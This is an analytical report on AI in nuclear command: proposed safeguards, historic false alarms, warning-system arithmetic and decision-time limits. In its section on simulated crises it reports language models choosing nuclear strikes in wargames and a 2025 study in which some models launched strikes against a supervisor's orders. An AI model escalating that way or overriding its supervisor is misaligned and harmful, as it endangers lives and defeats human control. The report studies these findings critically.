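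Other states could check very little about the reviews, which the network describes as "not requiring any negotiation, treaty, or verification". A rival could learn that a review had taken place, who led it and perhaps whether the legislature heard the results, as Congress did. The findings would stay secret, because a list of weaknesses in a nuclear command system would help anyone planning to attack it.

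This makes the proposal easy to accept but also easy to fake, since a government could advertise a superficial review. But a good review is useful even if other countries never hear about it. If Russia fixed a fault in its early warning system, for example, Americans would be safer. NTI and its partners have held workshops with experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Russia is not on that list, although its former foreign minister Igor Ivanov co-signed a 2023 call for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a review.

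### Firebreaks, reports and audits

The Arms Control Association wants states to agree on common rules. Its article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the November issue of Arms Control Today, argues in general terms that human launch authority will be meaningful only if security agreements turn the principle into operational safeguards. Kimball had suggested some safeguards in his July speech.

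One kind of safeguard, which he calls a firebreak, is an automatic barrier in a command system that blocks any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. For example, he says that AI used in early warning should remain "physically disconnected" from launch authority. Someone would then have to read a warning and act on it, so a false alarm could not trigger a launch by itself, and an intruder who took over the warning software could not send an order through it.

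This firebreak prevents an automatic launch, which governments say they don't want. It doesn't address the risk that a president will believe a false warning. Kimball's other proposals address more of that risk. He would ban AI from choosing new targets during a nuclear war, and he wants governments to give up plans that depend on prompt retaliation, which would leave more time to question a warning.

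He also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their AI tools and safeguards to a standing group of government experts. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), a September editorial, he called for independent audits as well, but did not specify who would carry them out. A national auditor with a security clearance seems feasible, but no nuclear-armed government is likely to let a foreign auditor into its command bunkers.

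Other states could therefore read the reports, ask questions and compare the answers with published budgets and contracts. They might notice some changes in how ready a rival's forces are to launch, but they couldn't see the wiring between early warning and launch systems, the software or the target lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over one another's nuclear weapons.

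Another of Kimball's proposals would be much easier to check. He wants the five nuclear-weapon states to freeze the number of long-range launchers they have, meaning missile silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and bombers. The United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, and China has about 550, counting silos it has not filled. Each state can count most of the others' launchers by satellite without their permission.

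Kimball's association is now trying to turn the general idea into a list of specific measures. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and describes a joint project with the association and a laboratory at Berkeley. The partners plan to draft the list, test the measures in tabletop exercises based on the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. That last stage matters because a rule written around an American president might not suit a country where generals control the weapons.

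### Testing the limits

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thinks exercises are crucial but insufficient. Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no simulation captures nuclear command in a real crisis, and that this is a reason for caution. Players in an exercise know their families are safe, so they may be more willing to question the software, or to launch, than they would be if the warning were real.

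An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence policy site, proposes instead a limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. A state could use any AI as long as the whole system stayed under the limit. The advantage of this rule is that it would cover bad information as well as automatic launches, whether or not a human is in the loop.

Compliance with a limit on the risk of accidental launch is hard to prove. If an event has never happened in n years, a standard statistical rule gives roughly 3/n as the highest yearly probability consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence. The nine nuclear-armed states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 country-years without an accidental launch, which is consistent with a risk as high as 3/500, or 0.6 percent per country per year. Confirming a limit of one in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 country-years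 without an accidental launch.

Engineers would instead have to estimate the risk as they do for nuclear power stations, by working out how often each component fails and how failures combine. Power station components fail often enough for engineers to collect data on them, but nobody has comparable data on how a language model, a tired duty officer and a frightened president would behave together. A numerical limit could still make a government look for the weakest point in its system, though another state would have little reason to trust the final figure.

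### What Washington and Beijing might both accept

In November, Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, announced a project to find measures that the American and Chinese governments might adopt (Perry World House, 2026). It doubts that the old two-superpower model of arms control can work for three nuclear powers with unresolved disputes, and it expects domestic politics to obstruct treaties in democracies and authoritarian states alike. But it thinks states might agree on AI in nuclear systems more readily than on AI or nuclear weapons alone, because concern about AI has already produced some cooperation.

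It also answers two common objections. The first is that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to last. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would still apply to systems being developed years later. The second is that private companies develop most of the technology. This may help, because commercial testing standards are already partly public, and a government can refer to them in an agreement without revealing a classified programme.

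If both governments agreed that any AI in early warning must pass a published test for how it handles corrupted data, each would have to write the test into its contracts and keep failed systems out of service. Each could read the standard and perhaps see it cited in the other's procurement documents, but could not see the other's test results, real sensor data or any system its military built in secret. Verification would be weak, but the two sides would have something more precise to discuss than whether control was "meaningful".

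Kimball urged Presidents Trump and Xi to open talks on these questions at their September 2026 summit in Washington. In a War on the Rocks article, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the 2024 American–Chinese statement on human control a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

### Do rules make nuclear weapons look manageable?

Supporters of disarmament can object that better rules would make the weapons seem safe enough to keep. A government that had passed its fail-safe review and installed its firebreaks could present itself as a responsible owner, and voters might stop worrying. States without nuclear weapons have long insisted at NPT meetings that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. The Arms Control Association partly agrees, writing in *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) that existing AI initiatives do not protect people from the dangers of "continued reliance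 on the nuclear balance of terror".

The usual reply is that a lower risk is worth having whether or not disarmament follows. This is right if the rules don't delay disarmament, but otherwise it depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is 1 percent a year and disarmament would come in 30 years, so that the total risk until then is about 26 percent. If rules on AI cut the yearly chance to 0.8 percent, the total over the same 30 years falls to about 21 percent. The rules would then have to delay disarmament by more than about seven and a half years to leave the world worse off. If disarmament were only ten years away, a delay of more than about two and a half years would be enough. If disarmament were never going to happen, the rules could not delay it, and the objection would fail.

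The disagreement is mostly about how close disarmament is and how much complacency the rules would cause. The Cold War gives each side some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to guard against accidental launches, but their arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. Those who put disarmament first can argue that these measures helped the two governments live with the build-up. However, nobody has shown that the governments would have built fewer weapons without a hotline, and the danger of nuclear war had to be reduced in the meantime.

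Rules can also spread without a treaty. In the 1960s American officials described their coded locks in public, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy them. Zhao, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction in an Era of Great Power Rivalry*, argues that once states acknowledge a risk, they often act alone to reduce it, even if they can't reach a formal agreement. This makes talks worthwhile even if they produce nothing inspectors could verify.

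### Common ground with the Holy See

Kimball, like the Holy See, wants nuclear weapons eliminated. He told the Castel Gandolfo meeting that Pope Leo was "correct" about deterrence, which Kimball described as "making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable". He and the Holy See also agree that a person who merely approves what a machine recommends is not in control.

Several of the proposals would help meet the encyclical's requirements for AI in war. A signed recommendation and an audit would make it easier to trace responsibility to a person, and giving up prompt retaliation would leave more time for human control. Regular reports to a group of experts would be a modest start on the international framework Leo wants.

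The Holy See would find it harder to support Kimball's request that nuclear-armed states declare that the "sole purpose" of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Such a declaration would rule out using nuclear weapons first, but it would also endorse deterrence, which the Holy See now condemns. States could adopt a firebreak or a fail-safe review without endorsing deterrence. The Holy See has also accepted imperfect interim arrangements before, including the NPT.

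## Does AI make nuclear war by mistake more likely?

Restricting AI in nuclear command is worthwhile only if AI could add to the danger. El-Kassis says it does, because it is fast, opaque and unpredictable. But tired officers and older computers have caused false alarms too, and governments keep the error rates of both people and software secret. The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from official statements, past false alarms, arithmetic, and experiments in which language models (programs such as ChatGPT that generate text) play leaders in a nuclear crisis.

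### Where AI is in use

The United States discloses more than the other eight nuclear-armed states, though not much. Its most ordinary plan is for maintenance. The Air Force keeps its data on the Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile, in about 60 disconnected systems and wants one AI interface for them, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. Bad advice from the AI about a worn part could leave a missile out of order, but it wouldn't make anyone think an attack had begun.

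The known use of AI in nuclear communications is defensive. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command. They also write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The Pentagon has used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran, but it is secret whether similar tools help draw up nuclear war plans.

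In March 2026 the commander of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, testified that AI was "integral" to its mission. That is hard to square with "back seat", but Kimball reports that the commander was referring to the analysis of "vast data streams", which could cover a great deal of routine intelligence work. In October 2024 the previous commander had raised the prospect of "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Admiral Richard Correll, the present commander, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it modernised nuclear command, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. It is unclear from these remarks which decisions the software informs.

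Early warning matters most for El-Kassis's claim. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track missiles, and that people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.

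In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that combines live video, satellite images, radar and secret intelligence reports, and produces alerts with confidence scores. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. The software should work with an analyst involved at each step, with a person supervising, or automatically. The project is for missile defence and space threats, not nuclear command as such, but a false report of incoming missiles could still alarm a president.

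The public record supports El-Kassis's statement that the use of AI is growing, at least in the United States. It doesn't show AI making launch decisions anywhere. Outsiders don't know which software processes live warning data, how often it is wrong, or whether any of it is used to draft options for using nuclear weapons. They know even less about Russia and China.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

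Software that classifies missile tracks might have made this worse, because the test's simulated missiles flew like real ones. Software that compared the display with the original sensor readings would have caught the mismatch immediately, but an ordinary program could have done that too. The Air Force chose an even simpler remedy and built a separate site for tests.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were very poor. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground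 radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the report.

A modern classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds would probably reject the signal that caused the 1983 false alarm. But the Soviet warning system had then been in service for only about a year, so examples were scarce, and software that learned from them could have made the same mistake with equal confidence. Petrov doubted the report of five missiles because he knew what a first strike is meant to achieve, which he could not have learned from an infrared image. A current language model could easily produce the same argument, but the officer on duty would still have to decide whether to believe it.

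On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway on a path like that of an American submarine-launched missile. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some analysts doubt that Russia ever came close to launching a nuclear strike.

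This is the case where AI might have helped most. Software that searched incoming notices for a launch at that place and time could have found Norway's message in seconds, though a well-kept database could have done the same. A classifier would have been less useful, because the rocket was larger than those Norway usually launched and looked like a missile on radar.

In 1979 and 1983, officers had a few minutes to compare the warning with sensors that the fault had not affected, and in 1995 they had a few minutes to watch where the rocket went. AI could have helped if it left those checks in place, but it could also have removed them by merging all the data into one answer.

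Famous cases of people correcting a false warning don't prove that people are more reliable than machines, because nobody writes about the times a computer discards a flash that a tired analyst would have reported. The alarms that became public are also, necessarily, ones that did not end in nuclear war.

### How speed, opacity and unpredictability could lead to a launch

Deciding quickly is dangerous when the evidence is not yet available. A faster computer could not have shortened the wait for evidence in 1983, when real missiles would have needed several minutes to rise above the horizon of Soviet radar, or in 1995, when the rocket had to fly for a while before anyone could tell where it was going.

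Suppose software mistakenly reports an attack after two seconds, based on data from one satellite, and bomber crews take off as a precaution. The rival sees the bombers and moves its mobile missiles out of their bases. The first state's satellites detect the missiles moving, and its officers take this as confirmation of the warning. Each side now has real signs that the other is preparing for war, all caused by one bad reading. If a human analyst had spent five minutes checking the first report, the error might have become obvious before the bombers left. Fast software doesn't have to cause this, because a government can get the result in two seconds and still wait for radar data before moving any forces.

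If an AI warning system doesn't show how it reached its conclusion, one fault could look like several pieces of evidence. Suppose an alert carries a confidence score of 97 percent. Satellites and radar may have separately detected missiles. Or a satellite may have reported missiles while radar detected nothing, and the software may have raised the score because of an intelligence report that relied on the same satellite. An officer who sees only the score can't tell which happened, and may pass the warning to the president as if several sources agreed. Officers in 1979 avoided this mistake by checking the sensors directly.

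Agahi gives an example from conventional warfare of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. During the Iran war, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, which greatly shortened the process. A strike on 28 February 2026 hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike shows that fast targeting is of little use if its information is wrong, though it does not establish how much the software contributed to the error.

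AI warning software is unpredictable partly because there has never been a nuclear missile attack for it to learn from. Developers have data on many real missile launches, from tests and recent wars, so the software may become very good at recognising missiles but remain poor at recognising an attack. Agahi draws the same distinction and says that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that AI may lack. In a crisis, a damaged satellite or a volley of conventional missiles might resemble nothing in the training data. The software would still have to give an answer, and leaders would be most inclined to believe a report of an attack at such a time. A rival or a third party could also deliberately produce misleading signals.

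Older software also had this weakness, as the false alarm from sunlit clouds in 1983 showed. Engineers could trace that fault, however, and add a check against another satellite. Errors in machine learning software are harder to explain, and retraining the software to remove one can introduce others. El-Kassis's three properties are therefore plausible causes of a mistaken launch, but none of them makes AI worse than the old system in every role.

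### Why most alarms would still be false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Let a be the chance of a real attack on a given day, d the share of attacks that the system detects, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

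As an invented example, suppose a real attack occurs on 1 day in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 10 million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

Now suppose AI cuts false alarms tenfold and still detects 99 percent of attacks. There would be 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. That is a large improvement, but still only about 9 percent of alarms would be real.

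The risk also depends on how often officers accept false alarms as real. Suppose officers using the old system wrongly accept 1 false alarm in 1,000. They would then accept one about every million days, or 2,700 years. If they were equally sceptical of the AI system, this would happen once in 10 million days. But officers who have seen fewer false alarms may trust each new one more. If they wrongly accepted 1 in 100, the risk would be the same as before AI, and if they accepted 1 in 50, it would be twice as high. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence, could therefore cancel the benefit of having fewer false alarms.

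An officer would be right to trust the AI system's alarms somewhat more than the old system's, and a good deal more in a crisis. If the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 1,000 a day, about half of the old system's alarms would be real, compared with about 91 percent of the AI system's. But about one in eleven of the AI system's alarms would still be false, and a false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis.

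A second, independent sensor would help more than the tenfold improvement. On an ordinary day, an alarm from the old satellite system has a 1 percent chance of being real. If a radar that detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false satellite alarms also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 91 percent. This works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If one AI program interpreted both, and a shared fault made it confirm half of the satellite's false alarms, the chance would be only about 2 percent. An independent check on the software therefore matters more than how capable the software is.

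Real systems produce many more minor alarms than this example assumes. A Senate report in 1980 counted 151 false alarms at NORAD in 18 months, four of which led to a higher state of alert for bombers or missiles. Officers dismissed nearly all of them early. A fair test of AI would have to count both the false alarms the software produces and the ones people fail to dismiss.

### The case that AI would reduce mistakes

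People who want AI in early warning are trying to solve the same problem that worries El-Kassis. Mexico's Braulio Fausto granted that AI can handle huge amounts of data, and Agahi describes more specific uses. AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, and it could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. Technical failures have caused several past false alarms, so the second use addresses a known cause.

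AI could also correct mistakes that people make. Officers get tired and forget notices, and in a crisis they may interpret ambiguous data as an attack because they expect one. A program doesn't get frightened, although it may have learned the same assumptions from its developers or its data.

Software that reduces false alarms by requiring more evidence will usually miss more real attacks too. If the software could only dismiss alarms, not raise them, it would add no false alarms. Assuming the existing system detects 99 percent of real attacks and the software wrongly dismisses 1 in 100 of those, detection would fall to about 98 percent. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after being hit by an attack it had failed to detect.

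The case for AI is strong in principle, but the evidence published so far is mostly plans. Northrop Grumman's software was still in development in 2024, and Agahi says it would bring benefits if it succeeds. The companies competing for the Pentagon's new project have to show that their products are faster and more accurate than existing systems. If those comparisons stay secret, the public will learn which company won but not how its product compared with existing systems.

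### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also contribute to a mistaken war by giving bad advice after the warning stage. An adviser might ask a language model to summarise a crisis or list a president's options, and the answer could make nuclear threats seem normal. Several researchers have tested how the models behind commercial chatbots handle such situations.

The best-known early experiment was by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of the same model each controlled an imaginary country and chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each simulation started with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them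 far more often, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

Three studies tested newer models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play rival nuclear powers against each other. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models to choose the best of several responses to a situation that experts had written. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models the final move of a board game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

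| Study | Design | Models | Runs | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries over 14 simulated days | 5 | 10 for each model and starting situation | 0 to 0.2% of actions for four models; about 7% for the one without safety training |
| Payne | Two nuclear powers, up to 40 turns | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Battlefield nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single multiple-choice questions, including 76 crisis scenarios | 8 | 5 for each prompt, about 380,000 answers in all | Under 2% of crisis answers for every model |
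| Touchent | One move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 9 | 30 for each model, situation and language | 0 to 100% |

The results differ mainly because the tests differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 studies. It launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs of the board game, used battlefield nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games against other models or itself, and chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to the crisis questions. None of these figures is the model's general rate of nuclear use.

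Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. It is worrying that no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, but a player that conceded would normally have fallen further behind. Deadlines also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game that had one.

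These games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Payne set the accident rate, so the games can't show how likely accidents are, but they do show that the closer a player gets to an all-out attack, the smaller the accident needed to cause one.

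Touchent's game made launching even more attractive, because a launch guaranteed victory at no risk and the instructions never mentioned civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The game is more useful for showing how easily a model's decision can change. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Instructing it to reason only in English raised the English figure to 93 percent, although the strategic situation was the same.

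Jensen and colleagues provide the best evidence of unpredictability, because they asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two advisers could ask the same question and get very different recommendations. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation. A military user could reduce that variation, but consistency would not make the advice safe. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

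Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use, making up 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States, so the pattern may not hold across tests.

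### From chatbots to military systems

None of these experiments tested early warning, so they aren't evidence for that part of El-Kassis's claim. A program that sorts infrared signals can't recommend a war, and a chatbot's choices in a game don't show how often such a program mistakes a cloud for a missile.

They are more relevant to software that advises people. A military system could well be built on a commercial model, and Rivera and colleagues note that companies such as Palantir and Scale AI were already working on language-model decision systems for the American government. Scale AI staff also helped write the 2026 benchmark. But a military version would have its own instructions, documents and limits, and Jensen and colleagues warn that any such system could behave differently from the models they tested. Companies have also released newer models since those tests.

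The experiments leave out most of what an adviser does. The benchmark didn't let models ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message, and in the games nobody could overrule the model. A good adviser to Petrov would have suggested waiting for radar to confirm the attack, but a model would earn little credit for that advice on multiple-choice questions about threats and strikes.

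The benchmark also has no human comparison. If people answered the same 76 scenarios as inconsistently as the models did, the models would add less new risk than the figures suggest. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, but that study had no nuclear options.

The experiments show that safety training doesn't reliably stop a language model from choosing nuclear use in a game, and that small changes in the question can alter the answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These results are reason enough not to give such a model control of a weapon, and to be suspicious of any single recommendation it makes. They aren't evidence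 that a government has given a model that control or trusted its recommendations without suspicion.

Armed forces could test early-warning software much better by running it beside the existing system for several years, without connecting it to any alert, and counting each system's false alarms and missed launches. They could also add faults like those of 1979 and 1983 and see whether officers with the software caught them more often than officers without it. No nuclear-armed government appears to have published such a comparison.

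## Can people keep control when decisions speed up?

Even if a warning is probably right, someone still has to decide how to respond. Catholic Culture quoted El-Kassis as saying that AI is "potentially reducing the time available" for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Whether he is right depends on how much time that kind of control takes and how much was available before AI.

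### What the three words require

Human control is effective if the person's decision changes what happens. An early warning officer has effective control if superiors wait when the officer doubts an alarm, and the software doesn't send them the same alarm anyway. A head of state has it only if they can realistically choose to wait and no weapons launch if they don't respond.

"Self-aware" is harder to define. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" in a post on X (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). "Informed" and "self-aware" may both be translations of the Italian *consapevole*, which can mean knowing the facts or being conscious of what one is doing. An informed officer knows which sensors reported a launch and what confidence level the software gave. A self-aware officer would also notice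 how much they were relying on the software and whether they were too tired or frightened to judge it.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) reports an experiment on spotting undersea threats in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out likely targets did not improve their detection when they were alert, but with it their detection did not get worse as they tired. An officer on a night shift could therefore perform adequately with such software and still be a poor judge of their own mistakes.

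The encyclical calls for responsibility to be traceable to people so that someone can answer for a decision afterwards. After a nuclear war, there might be no court or parliament left to hold them to account. Most of that accountability therefore has to come before any war, from the people who chose the software, set its alarm level and decided how fast a president must respond.

Leo's October wording also uses "oversight" where the encyclical uses "control". Someone who oversees a process may only be able to interrupt it, whereas a process under human control should not continue unless a person acts. If a president has two minutes and cannot decide, a launch goes ahead if the president can only interrupt it, but not if it requires the president to act.

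A rule that a human must approve the launch requires much less, because a president who simply agrees to the software's recommendation has met it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI moves sensing, targeting and "elements of judgment" into the system without replacing the human decision outright. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, not software that analyses intelligence or gives commanders a ranked list of actions. Before AI gets anywhere near launch authority, Payne expects it to spread into target selection, judgements about escalation and crisis communication, which an approval rule would not cover.

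### The minutes a leader has

A government that wants to launch its land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them has to fit every step into the flight time. The minutes left for the decision are:

D = T − (w + a + b + e)

Here T is the flight time, w is the time satellites need to detect and report a launch, a is the time officers take to assess it, b is the time needed to reach and brief the leader, and e is the time between the leader's order and the missiles leaving their silos.

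Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, wrote that warning crews had about three minutes to give a first assessment. He also estimated that silo missiles would launch about five minutes after a president's order. The detection and briefing times below are assumptions, and 12 minutes is one plausible flight time for a missile from a nearby submarine.

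| Step | Land-based missile, Russia to the United States | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Satellites detect and report the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Officers make a first assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Aides reach and brief the president | 4 | 4 |
| The order goes out and missiles leave their silos | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 17 | −1 |

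Seventeen minutes is close to a best case, because it assumes that aides find the president at once and that nobody asks to hear the assessment again. In the false alarm of November 1979, officers took about six minutes to rule out an attack, twice as long as Blair's figure for a first assessment. Ground radar would detect missiles from Russia perhaps 10 to 15 minutes after launch. The order would have to go out by minute 25, so a president who waited for radar until minute 15 would have ten minutes left.

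With the submarine, there is no time to decide. The actual times are a little longer for the silos, which are far inland, but shorter for Washington, which is near the coast. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. India and Pakistan are neighbours, and a missile from one could reach the other's capital in well under ten minutes.

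The deadline depends on policy as well as physics, because it applies only to a government that wants to fire before the incoming missiles land. A government willing to wait until after the attack can take hours to decide, if enough of its weapons survive, along with someone authorized to use them.

### What AI could add or take away

AI could shorten the assessment and briefing, which take seven minutes in the table, though it cannot change how long a missile takes to arrive. If software cut those steps to two minutes, the president would have 22 minutes to decide instead of 17 against the land-based missile, and four minutes instead of none against the submarine-launched one. The effect would then be the opposite of what El-Kassis describes.

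Some of the extra time would be less useful because the president would still be waiting for radar to confirm the warning. But they could use it to ask what else might explain the signal.

Governments also might not use the minutes saved to give the person deciding more time. In conventional war, armed forces have used faster analysis to attack more targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that American commanders in the Iran war used an AI system called Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. This helped them strike thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. A team that small has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

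*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates the change in speed by comparing a traditional process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. One officer reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each, compared with more than two working days at the older pace. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that human judgement risks becoming a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

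A president in a nuclear crisis would not face 50 targets a day, so this kind of pressure applies more to the analysts and planners who decide what the president sees. Most evidence about speed also comes from conventional operations. One American experiment with AI planning tools involved six companies and used unclassified imitations of the real command networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). Getting new software certified for the real networks could have taken months. Nobody can work out from such a test how many minutes AI would save in nuclear command.

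AI could also shorten the time for a decision in other ways. If a rival's software became good at finding mobile missiles, a government might feel that it had to move or use its own missiles earlier in a crisis. It would then lose days of diplomacy before any launch, which are not included in the table. Ground radar detects hypersonic glide weapons later than ordinary missiles, but this is more because they fly lower than because of AI.

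An early answer also puts pressure on officers to act before checking it. Suppose software reports an attack within five seconds, and the rules tell officers to wait for radar. An officer who waits risks withholding a true warning from the president, while one who passes on a false alarm has only followed the machine, so most people would pass it on. Officers will keep following the rule only if their superiors defend those who wait, even when the warning turns out to be true.

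El-Kassis was therefore right to say "potentially". Once missiles are in the air, AI seems more likely to save minutes than to use them up. The more plausible danger is in the crisis beforehand, when governments may feel that a faster rival leaves them no time to talk.

### Experiments with AI advice

Extra minutes help only if people use them to question the software. The usual reason to doubt that they would is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Researchers also study the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

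*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest. It was run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

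People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was highest, at 25 percent, among those with a moderate background in AI and lowest, at 16 percent, among those with the most. People seem to trust AI more after learning a little about it and to become careful once they know a lot. The advice was often right, so these figures measure how often AI swayed people, not how often it misled them.

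In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice about a plane that people could easily have identified for themselves, the cadets still had an 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. Both figures are adjusted for things like age, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds.

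The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing". The researchers see this as well-judged trust, and outside the experiment it often would be. But in the experiment, the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the untested one, so the description alone was enough to sway the cadets. Petrov, by contrast, was not swayed by the computer's top reliability rating in 1983.

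Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. However, the comparison seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in about 44 percent of them, there should have been roughly 520 easy trials with AI advice, and the comparison covers 516.

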